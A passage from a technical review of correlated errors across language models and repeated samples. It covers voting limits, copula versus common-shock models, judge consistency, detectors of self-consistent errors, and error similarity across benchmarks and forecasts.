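- none is wrong on 0.64 − t

None of these can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.08. Per 1,000 questions, the two extremes and the midpoint look like this:

| | t = 0 | t = 0.04 | t = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 640 | 600 | 560 |
| One model wrong | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Two models wrong | 240 | 120 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 40 | 80 |
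| Majority wrong | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| Ceiling for a perfect selector | 100% | 96% | 92% |

The statistics for each model and each pair are the same in all three columns. The majority is wrong on 0.24 − 2t of the questions, where t is the share that all three models get wrong. Its error rate therefore ranges from 24%, which is worse than any single model, down to 8%. Voting does best where the all-wrong rate is highest because the total overlap between pairs is fixed. A question that all three models get wrong accounts for three overlapping pairs but only one wrong majority, whereas the same overlap spread over three questions would produce three wrong majorities.

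In Chen's own, more extreme example, three models are each wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. If the errors were fully independent, all three models would be wrong on one question in eight, but the actual figure can be as low as zero or as high as one in four. Pairwise data do set an upper limit, since all the models can't fail together more often than any two of them do. In the first example, that limit is 8%.

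### Common shocks and copulas

Estimating β from pairwise correlations therefore requires an assumption about the joint distribution of failures across models. Chen compares two such assumptions, which give very different estimates for large pools of models.

The common-shock model divides questions into two kinds. A share π of them defeat every model. On the rest, each model errs independently with probability ε. A single model's error rate is then π + (1 − π)ε, and the all-wrong rate for m models is

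β = π + (1 − π)εᵐ

As the pool grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and β approaches π. In the three-model example, each model is wrong on 20% of questions and both models in any pair are wrong on 8%, so π is 1/17, or about 5.9%, and ε is 15%.

A copula is a rule for combining separate probabilities into a joint distribution. The Gaussian copula uses the hidden scores behind tetrachoric correlation and assumes that those of all the models together follow a multivariate normal distribution. In the simplest version, every pair has the same correlation r, and each model's score is

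√r × U + √(1 − r) × (the model's own random part)

Here U is a normal random variable that all the models share, and a low U means a hard question. If τ is the threshold below which a model errs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a model is wrong at a given U is

θ = Φ[(τ − √r U) / √(1 − r)]

Once we fix U, the models err independently, so β is the average of θᵐ. Fitting both assumptions to the same error rates and the same pairs gives these all-wrong rates:

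| Models in the pool | Common shock | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 0.03% |

The two columns agree for pairs because we fitted them to pairs. With 50 models they differ by a factor of more than 200.

Chen proves that the ratio between the two models' values of β grows without limit as language models are added. For any r below 1, the copula's θ can come close to 1 on a very hard question but never reaches it. Raising a number below 1 to higher and higher powers takes it to zero, so the copula's β also falls to zero. In the common-shock model, θ is exactly 1 on a group of questions, so β stays above zero however many language models we add. If real questions include such a group, a Gaussian copula fitted to pairs will underestimate β, and the error will grow with the pool. A similar weakness is known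 in finance, where analysts used Gaussian copulas to model many borrowers defaulting together.

The comparison is fair only if the copula uses the tetrachoric correlation. In our example, using φ (0.25) instead of r (0.44) would make the copula predict that a pair fails together on 6.1% of questions instead of the actual 8%, so it would be wrong even before we added a third model. An earlier version of Chen's analysis made this mistake and found that the copula underestimated β by a factor of 32 on one mathematics benchmark. With the tetrachoric correlation, the factor was about 2.5.

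### An error floor and a dispute about the copula

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula to ask how accurate a very large group of models could become on yes-or-no questions. They assume that all the models are equally accurate, with an error rate p below one half, and equally correlated. With an unlimited number of models, the share that is wrong on a question settles at θ, so the majority is wrong whenever θ exceeds one half. In the formula above, that happens when U is below τ/√r. The error rate of the vote therefore approaches

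Φ[Φ⁻¹(p) / √r]

They prove that no other way of combining the answers does better under these assumptions. When each model has an error rate of 20% and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.44, the floor on the combined error rate is about 10%. The floor falls to zero as the correlation approaches zero, and rises to 20% when the correlation reaches 1 and the extra models add nothing.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may add more information than another strong model that repeats the same answers. The researchers therefore build a group one model at a time, adding whichever provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the group's existing answers provide. On a medical benchmark, five models chosen this way had an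 error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate.

Their analysis also shows that correlated errors can be useful if their pattern is known. The first column of the three-model table is an extreme case. If the questions are yes-or-no, the models disagree on 360 of them, and the lone dissenter is right on 240 of those. Choosing the dissenter's answer whenever the models disagree would give an error rate of 12% across all the questions, half that of the majority vote.

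The papers by Chen and by Turkmen and colleagues mostly calculate different things. Turkmen and colleagues' floor is the error rate of the best way to combine answers when nobody knows which models are right, while Chen's β is the error rate that would remain even with a perfect selector. Chen presents the 67-model results as the opposite of Turkmen and colleagues' conclusion and argues that their copula is too optimistic about joint failure. In the appendix, however, Chen accepts the floor formula for majority voting under a Gaussian copula.

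An assumption can be too optimistic about β and too pessimistic about voting at the same time. With the error rates and pairs used above, the Gaussian copula predicts that an unlimited vote would be wrong on 10% of questions, while a perfect selector would almost never be wrong. Under the common-shock model, both would be wrong on 5.9%. A developer who trusted the copula would work on better selection, because the pool would contain a right answer to almost every question. If the common-shock model were correct, selection could not improve on the vote, and the developer would need a source that could answer the questions every model gets wrong.

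The papers disagree about whether a Gaussian copula describes real errors. Turkmen and colleagues fitted one to the errors of 12 models on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions, with a separate correlation for each pair of models. They then simulated errors from it, and the distribution of how many models failed together closely matched the observed one. In both, nine or more models rarely failed on the same question.

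Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems that required a written answer. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the single-factor copula predicted 2.1%. Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which allows more joint failure in extreme cases, predicted 2.6%. When Chen drew smaller pools at random from the 67, the copula was accurate for pools of two, and its underestimate grew steadily with the size of the pool.

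These findings are compatible. A gap that grows with the pool would be harder to see with 12 models than with 67, and when joint failures are rare, it is hard to see on a chart whether the copula underestimates them by half. Unanimous failure should also be less common on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

Chen's result rests on 17 problems that every model got wrong, so the 90% interval for the underestimate is wide, from a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. The result is good evidence that the copulas miss some joint failure on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that there is any problem every possible model would get wrong. If 67 models each had an independent 99% chance of getting a problem wrong, all 67 would get it wrong about half the time.

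## Measurements: asking one model the same question many times

To estimate ρ for a single model, researchers need a log of the model's repeated answers to every question, with each answer graded. Mathematics problems suit this because a program can grade the answers.

### Mathematics problems answered thousands of times

Bay and Yearick calculated ρ from logs that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues released in 2024. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had answered each problem up to 10,000 times. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The last column below is p + ρ(1 − p), calculated from Bay and Yearick's figures.

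| Benchmark | Model | Error rate | ρ (95% interval) | Error rate after one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 23% | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) | 59% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 7% | 0.41 (0.24–0.54) | 45% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 73% | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 86% |
| MATH | Llama 3 70B | 52% | 0.61 (0.54–0.66) | 81% |

The larger model made far fewer errors on both benchmarks, but its errors weren't consistently more or less clustered than the smaller model's. Its ρ was slightly lower on GSM8K, where the intervals overlap almost completely, and higher on MATH.

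Voting still helped on GSM8K, lowering the error rate from 23% to 13% for the 8B model and from 7% to 3% for the 70B model. Almost every problem had at least one right answer among the 10,000. Bay and Yearick couldn't measure voting on MATH because their program could not read the format of its answers.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of 500 competition problems 256 times at a temperature of 0.8. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems. Accuracy from voting among the answers levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. On a typical problem, the 256 answers were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 13 different answers.

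Bay and Yearick calculated the 0.0007 reported earlier for this log's five sessions by comparing each problem's success rate across sessions and subtracting the variation expected from 256 random draws. The 95% interval is 0.0005 to 0.0009. The test used one fixed model with fixed settings, so it didn't measure what happens when a company updates a model between sessions.

All these results come from older models solving mathematics problems. The value of ρ could be quite different for factual recall, because a long calculation can go wrong at a different step each time, while recalling a birthday requires only a single fact.

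### Repeated judgments of the same answer

Zhang and Martinez, both at Google, measured ρ for models that judge other models' answers. Each item had a reasoning question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and the judge decided whether the two answers agreed. Human annotators had already labelled every item. The researchers took 150 items from a benchmark called VerifyBench, where half the candidate answers are right, and 100 from a harder version, where most are wrong.

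Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judged each item ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. One was the benchmark's own prompt, one also asked for a difficulty rating, and one withheld the reference answer so that the judge had to solve the problem itself. Of the 52,500 resulting judgments, 94% contained a usable verdict.

A good judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, so its repeated verdicts on an item will agree because they are correct. Zhang and Martinez therefore calculated the correlation separately for items with right candidate answers and items with wrong ones. On the balanced benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the models and prompts, and ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The results below are for the benchmark's own prompt. Each error rate is the average of the judge's false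 acceptance and false rejection rates, because half the candidate answers were right.

| Judge | Error rate | ρ | Effective sample size of ten judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45.4% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.0% | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.9% | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5% | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.5% | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.7% | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.6% | 0.72 | 1.34 |

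Gemma 3 1B's verdicts were barely more accurate than chance, yet it repeated them about as reliably as Gemma 4 26B, which was right more than 95% of the time. A judge's consistency therefore doesn't indicate its accuracy. Zhang and Martinez found no apparent relation between ρ and a model's size, its family or whether it reasons at length by default.

Across both benchmarks and all three prompts, the fitted values imply that even an unlimited number of judgments would provide only as much information as 1.04 to 3.13 independent ones. This is an extrapolation, since nobody collected more than ten judgments per item. An analyst who treated the ten as independent would typically report a standard error that is too small by a factor of 2.7.

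The difficulty ratings made it possible to test whether models can tell which items they will get wrong. Judges made more errors on items they rated harder, but the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.31. Adjusting for the ratings removed less than 15% of the excess variation for four of the six models that allowed the comparison, and at most 35% for the other two. Most of the clustering came from differences between items that the judges' ratings didn't capture.

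These values of ρ are mostly higher than those for the mathematics logs, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. A judge chooses between two verdicts, whereas a model solving a problem can produce many answers. Zhang and Martinez also used a setting that discards the least likely tokens, which makes answers more repetitive.

### Clustering beyond question difficulty

The values of ρ above don't distinguish between questions that are hard for every model and questions that one model happens to get wrong. Buran and Čadek try to separate the two in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML.

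They start from the Rasch model, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It gives every test-taker an ability and every task a difficulty, and the chance of success, s, depends only on the gap between them:

log[s / (1 − s)] = ability − difficulty

The ordinary Rasch model treats repeated attempts at a task as independent draws with success rate s, so the number of successes is binomial. Buran and Čadek instead use a beta-binomial distribution, which lets each test-taker's success rate on each task differ from the Rasch prediction. A parameter κ controls how much the rates differ. In the usual notation, the rate follows a Beta(κs, κ(1 − s)) distribution, and the extra correlation between attempts is 1/(κ + 1).

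Suppose a model has a predicted success rate of 50% on each of ten equally difficult tasks. If κ is very large, it succeeds on about half its attempts at every task. If κ is close to zero, it succeeds every time on about five of the tasks and never on the others. The average score and the difficulty of the tasks are the same in both cases. κ measures the clustering that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty.

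For one model, the two sources combine in the same way as the two parts of Bay and Yearick's correlation. If ρ_d is the correlation that differences in difficulty would produce alone, then

ρ = ρ_d + (1 − ρ_d) / (κ + 1)

With a ρ_d of 0.30 and a κ of 1.5, for example, the total is 0.58.

Buran and Čadek applied their model to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools). The beta-binomial model fitted both sets of results much better than the binomial model. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty in their scores.

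This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that success rates hardly drift between sessions. A model with a peculiar weakness on one task will have it in every session, so the weakness will show up only when we compare the model with others. Extra correlation could also come from attempts sharing a broken tool or an overloaded server. We can't tell which of these happened from the number of successes on each task.

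*HoF-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in computer security, where AI systems made repeated passes over code with known vulnerabilities. It scored statistical models on how well they predicted results left out of the fitting, and the beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21. The score did not clearly change when the model allowed some vulnerabilities to separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others.

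*HoF-Bench* attributes the gap to correlation between repeated passes, but systems that are good at different kinds of vulnerability would produce the same pattern. *HoF-Bench* itself cites an analysis of 50 models and 50 vulnerabilities that used three separate abilities instead of one.

There is also some evidence on how error rates are distributed across questions. The shape matters because voting can have very different effects on two distributions with the same mean and ρ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separated the noise in models' answers from the noise in the choice of questions across many benchmarks, and found that a beta distribution fitted the results well. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which covers only reasoning benchmarks, uses a mixture of beta distributions. This can represent a separate group of questions that a model almost always gets wrong, which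 a single beta distribution may miss.

### Failures within agent tasks

An agent can fail in several ways within one task. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 600 computer tasks in which other agents had supplied misleading or outdated information. To complete a task, the agent must pass every required check (about 5.5 per task on average), such as whether it corrected a file or released a shared lock. The analysis concerns different checks within a single attempt, so it does not measure ρ.

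GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks and completed 28.7% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed 13.8%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 25.2% and 10.8%. All 15 models completed more tasks than they would have with independent failures, because their failed checks were concentrated in fewer tasks.

Lai and colleagues also calculated how much more likely a check is to fail when another check in the same task has failed. They call this "co-failure lift", although it concerns a single model. A lift of 1 means failures are independent. On tasks of nine steps or fewer, the lift was significantly above 1 for 11 of the 15 models, and it reached 2.26 for Kimi K3. On tasks of 12 steps or more, it stayed between 0.99 and 1.06. The researchers conclude that an early mistake ruins a short task, while long tasks fail through separate mistakes that build up.

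The figures are better evidence that failures bunch together than that one mistake causes the next. Checks would also fail together if some short tasks were hard throughout. The long-task result is puzzling too. GPT-6 Astra passed about 58% of the checks on long tasks. If each task had 5.5 independent checks, it would have completed about 5% of the tasks, but it completed 18.6%. Unless long tasks have far fewer checks, their failures must also be bunched, and the breakdown by length may be measuring something narrower.

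The study also used repetition in its grading. For many of the checks, a language model gave three verdicts and the majority set the grade. The three verdicts were unanimous in 97.5% of 19,419 cases, but repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, as Gemma 3 1B showed. The grades are better supported by two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which largely agreed with them.

### Wrong answers that never vary

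Tan and colleagues examined both the content and the frequency of wrong answers to factual questions. They gave science questions from the SciQ benchmark and trivia questions from TriviaQA to nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples to see whether the error was self-consistent, meaning that the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A language model graded the answers, and a manual review of 300 grades found one mistake.

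Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their mistakes.

One possible reason is that models of all sizes learn the same misconceptions. Another is that larger models put more probability on a single answer at a given temperature, so errors that would vary in a small model become fixed in a large one. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out many nearly fixed errors, because a single different answer classifies an error as inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match it only 46% of the time.

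The formula for semantic entropy explains why the method misses self-consistent errors. A program draws several answers to a question, ten in this study, and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

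Tan and colleagues compared this method with three others on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. One uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and another prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The third is a probe, a small neural network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both sets of questions.

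| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on two models' internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it fell to about chance on self-consistent ones. This drop is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors whose meaning didn't vary and then tested a detector that measures variation in meaning. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary in meaning, which makes them look more suspicious than the wrong answers that don't. The declines for the other detectors are more informative, because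 the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't involve token probabilities or internal states.

The probe performed best, but it has to be trained on graded answers. When the researchers trained it on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, its scores on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

Tan and colleagues' remedy relies on their finding that a second model repeated only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors. They gave the first model's answer to the second model, trained another probe on the second model's internal states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for every model on both sets of questions, by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and testing used the same kind of question and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they didn't.

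Some of this improvement probably comes from using a more knowledgeable model, not just a different one. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding Qwen2.5-72B raised the score to 0.869, and the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's internal states. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised the score to 0.845, compared with 0.836 for a Qwen model of the same size. Using a model from a different family may therefore also help, though a gap of about 0.01 on one set of questions is weak evidence.

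### Which detectors can catch which errors

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by the kind of detector that could catch them. It classifies each wrong answer by whether the model repeats it when asked again and whether the model gave its tokens a high probability. The name comes from the initials of the four resulting categories.

| | Answer varies | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency checks or a judge | Entrenched: only a judge with independent training |
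| Low token probability | Confabulation: any of the three kinds of detector | Knotted: token probability or a judge |

Consistency checks, including semantic entropy, miss errors in the right-hand column, and token probabilities miss those in the top row. Both methods miss entrenched errors. A second model acting as judge may catch these, unless it learned the same error in training.

Chauhan tested this on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and five samples per question at temperature 1. On trivia, the best detector of each kind scored 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.63 to 0.68 for the two stronger models. This may be because entrenched errors make up a larger share of stronger models' mistakes, an explanation that agrees with Tan and colleagues' results.

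The most direct support comes from wrong answers on which a judge and a consistency check disagreed. In 72% of these disagreements for Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a benchmark about people and things of varying fame, the judge caught an error that the consistency check had missed.

Chauhan also predicted which category different kinds of question would fall into. Questions about obscure subjects fell most often into the confabulation category (38% to 50%), and those about famous subjects fell most often into the entrenched one (53% to 87%). Only 45 questions were about famous subjects. The groups also add up to 499 of the 500 questions, so the percentages evidently include right answers. A right answer about a famous person is also likely to be confident and repeatable, so the result is poor evidence of entrenched errors.

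All three kinds of detector did badly on questions that have no answer. The models confidently invented answers to 88% to 93% of 500 such questions, and even the best detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.59. One detector, which prompted GPT-4o to judge whether its own answer was true, scored 0.33, so it tended to rate the invented answers as more likely to be true than the few acceptable responses.

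Chauhan's explanation is that the models repeat the same confident invention every time and that the judges lack the knowledge to catch it. The evidence for this is fairly good for Llama-3-8B, where 62% of responses were in the entrenched category and 27% in drift. It is much weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini. Their consistency scores were based on exact matches in wording and were zero on every question, so they provided no evidence that the two models repeated their inventions.

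Llama-3-8B's internal states may contain a little more information than its answers do. A probe on the last layer did no better than chance on the unanswerable questions, but one on an earlier layer scored 0.63. Chauhan recommends that developers identify unanswerable questions before scoring the answers, and have the system decline them or look for information elsewhere.

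## Measurements: comparing many models on the same questions

Researchers can find clusters of errors in one model's answers, but to learn whether other models fail on the same questions, they need many models' answers to the same set of questions. Some public leaderboards publish these answers along with the overall scores, so anyone can compare hundreds of models without running them.

### How often two models choose the same wrong option

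Kim and colleagues found that when both models in a pair were wrong, the two models chose the same option 60% of the time on Helm's 14,042 questions and 42% of the time on HuggingFace's 12,032. Part of this gap arises because Helm's questions have fewer options, so two models are more likely to match by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, the models scored 0.40 on Helm and 0.34 on HuggingFace.

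Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs matched more often than chance. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, so a customer who used one to check the other would have missed almost all of these errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

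The researchers then estimated how the matching rate depends on what two models have in common. The first row below gives the rate for two models of average accuracy that share neither a company nor, on HuggingFace, a base architecture. The other rows give the change from that rate in percentage points.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
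| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not recorded |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, how often two models chose the same wrong option depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two highly accurate models from different companies did so more often than two average models from one company. Chen also found that the company made little difference among 15 recent models. On a mixture of four benchmarks, the average error correlation (φ) was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

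The link with accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Better models may be converging on the same mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may more often have a faulty answer key or one especially tempting wrong option. Models would give matching answers to those questions even if they had little else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to the right one than others.

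They also tested a task without a fixed list of answers. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with each other at about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings, since an unusually harsh human score makes every model look too generous.

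In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none. Many of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the simulation measures how similar the models' rankings are but not how often they are wrong.

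### Adjusting for accuracy and chance

Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out how often two models fail together, because it starts from the questions that both got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both joint failure and matching answers. They started from error consistency, which other researchers had devised to compare image-recognition systems with people:

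error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The formula subtracts chance agreement because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. Two models with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, while two that are each right half the time agree on 50%.

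Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so a pair of models that were always wrong in different ways would get the highest possible score. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two models as agreeing only if they give the same answer. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If one model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is the chance that two answers, one drawn from each model's probabilities, would match.

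For questions with m options, if the two models assign average probabilities of a₁ and a₂ to the correct one, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. CAPA then uses the same formula as error consistency, so 0 means the agreement expected from independent models and 1 means complete agreement. If the probabilities aren't available, the option a model chose gets a probability of 1.

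Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. Both are wrong on 80 of the same questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 48 of those. They agree on the 680 questions that both get right and on the 48 matching errors, or 72.8% of all questions. Chance agreement is 65.3%, so CAPA is 0.22. CAPA would be 0.31 if all 80 errors matched and 0.08 if none did. Error consistency is 0.25 in all three cases, and φ has the same value because the models are equally accurate.

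The baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options equally tempting. Real benchmarks don't satisfy either assumption, so we can't tell from a positive CAPA whether two models have similar weaknesses or some of the questions are just very hard or misleading.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, another set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models had more similar errors on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to make the errors varied again.

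This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies aren't independent. Both used the HuggingFace leaderboard, so many of the same models and answers probably appear in each. Both include only models available by early 2025.

Shared errors also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and after adjusting for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

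### Questions that defeat every model

Comparing models in pairs can't determine the all-wrong rate, which requires counting the questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. Chen did this for several benchmarks in a single-author June 2026 preprint from the company KAIKAKU. The last column gives the rate predicted by a single-factor Gaussian copula fitted to pairs of models. For the second and third rows, this prediction is the observed rate divided by Chen's ratio of observed to predicted rates.

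| Questions | Models | All models wrong | Rate (95% interval) | Predicted from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 0.5% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 2.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) | – |

MATH-500 and MATH-Hard are both sets of competition mathematics problems, so they don't provide evidence from different fields. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The model pools also differ in size, and adding models can lower the all-wrong rate but not raise it, so we can't conclude that programming produces more shared failures than mathematics. The 67 models would probably have solved some of the five programming problems that all 18 models failed.

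These rates depend on very few questions. On MATH-500, the interval lies above both the 2.1% prediction and the 2.3% predicted when each pair of models has its own correlation. But if the answer key was wrong or the marking program rejected correct answers on five of the 17 problems, the rate would fall to 3.6% and its interval would start at about 1.9%, below both predictions. Correcting those marks would also lower the predictions somewhat.

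The programming result is even less certain. Giving every pair its own correlation raises the prediction to about 4.7%, well within the interval for the observed rate. To exclude faulty problems, Chen kept only the 63 of 140 collected problems for which the marking program accepted a known correct solution. The median problem had 20 tests, and a model's program had to pass all of a problem's tests within three times the official time limit.

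All 67 models were ordinary chat models, because Chen excluded versions designed for extended reasoning. The best of them solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems. All 67, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the same 17 problems wrong, but versions of these or other models with more time to reason might solve some of them.

Despite these limits, the results show that the average error correlation is a poor guide to how often all the models in a large pool fail together. The average φ was 0.27 for the programming problems and 0.25 for GPQA-Diamond, but all the models failed together on 7.9% of the programming problems and on none of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Much of the difference may come from the format, since at least one model in a large pool will usually guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. When Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed together on some GPQA-Diamond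 questions too.

Guessing alone can't explain the 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models failed in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*. If 37 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, as each of these had, all of them would miss the right answer only about 2% of the time. They would have had to guess on nearly 8,000 questions to produce 160 unanimous failures, but a typical pair of models got only about 4,600 wrong in common. Most of the 160 must therefore be questions where a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key led the models away from the keyed answer.

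The models were rarely unanimous about which wrong option to choose. If they had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option on each of these questions. The actual share varied fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

### Shared errors in forecasts and estimates

Numerical answers let researchers measure the size and direction of errors as well as their frequency. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so a model might have learned some of them in training. Each error was the model's forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, a forecast of 70% for an event that didn't happen has an error of 0.7.

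The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, which averages to 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

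The correlation is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The same outcome enters every model's error on a question, so even forecasters who have nothing in common will have correlated errors. Suppose 40% of the events happen and two people choose their forecasts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and the forecasts 0.04, so the correlation between the two people's errors is 0.24/0.28, or 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures.

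The models' forecasts were somewhat related to the outcomes, which would make the right baseline lower than 0.86, but we can't tell how much lower from the published correlations. Comparing forecasts separately for events that did and didn't happen would remove the problem. A clearer sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the probability of yes, on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

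*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and each answered every question about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of 1 and one ten times too low had an error of −1.

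They divided each error into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + the question's effect on that model + random variation between answers

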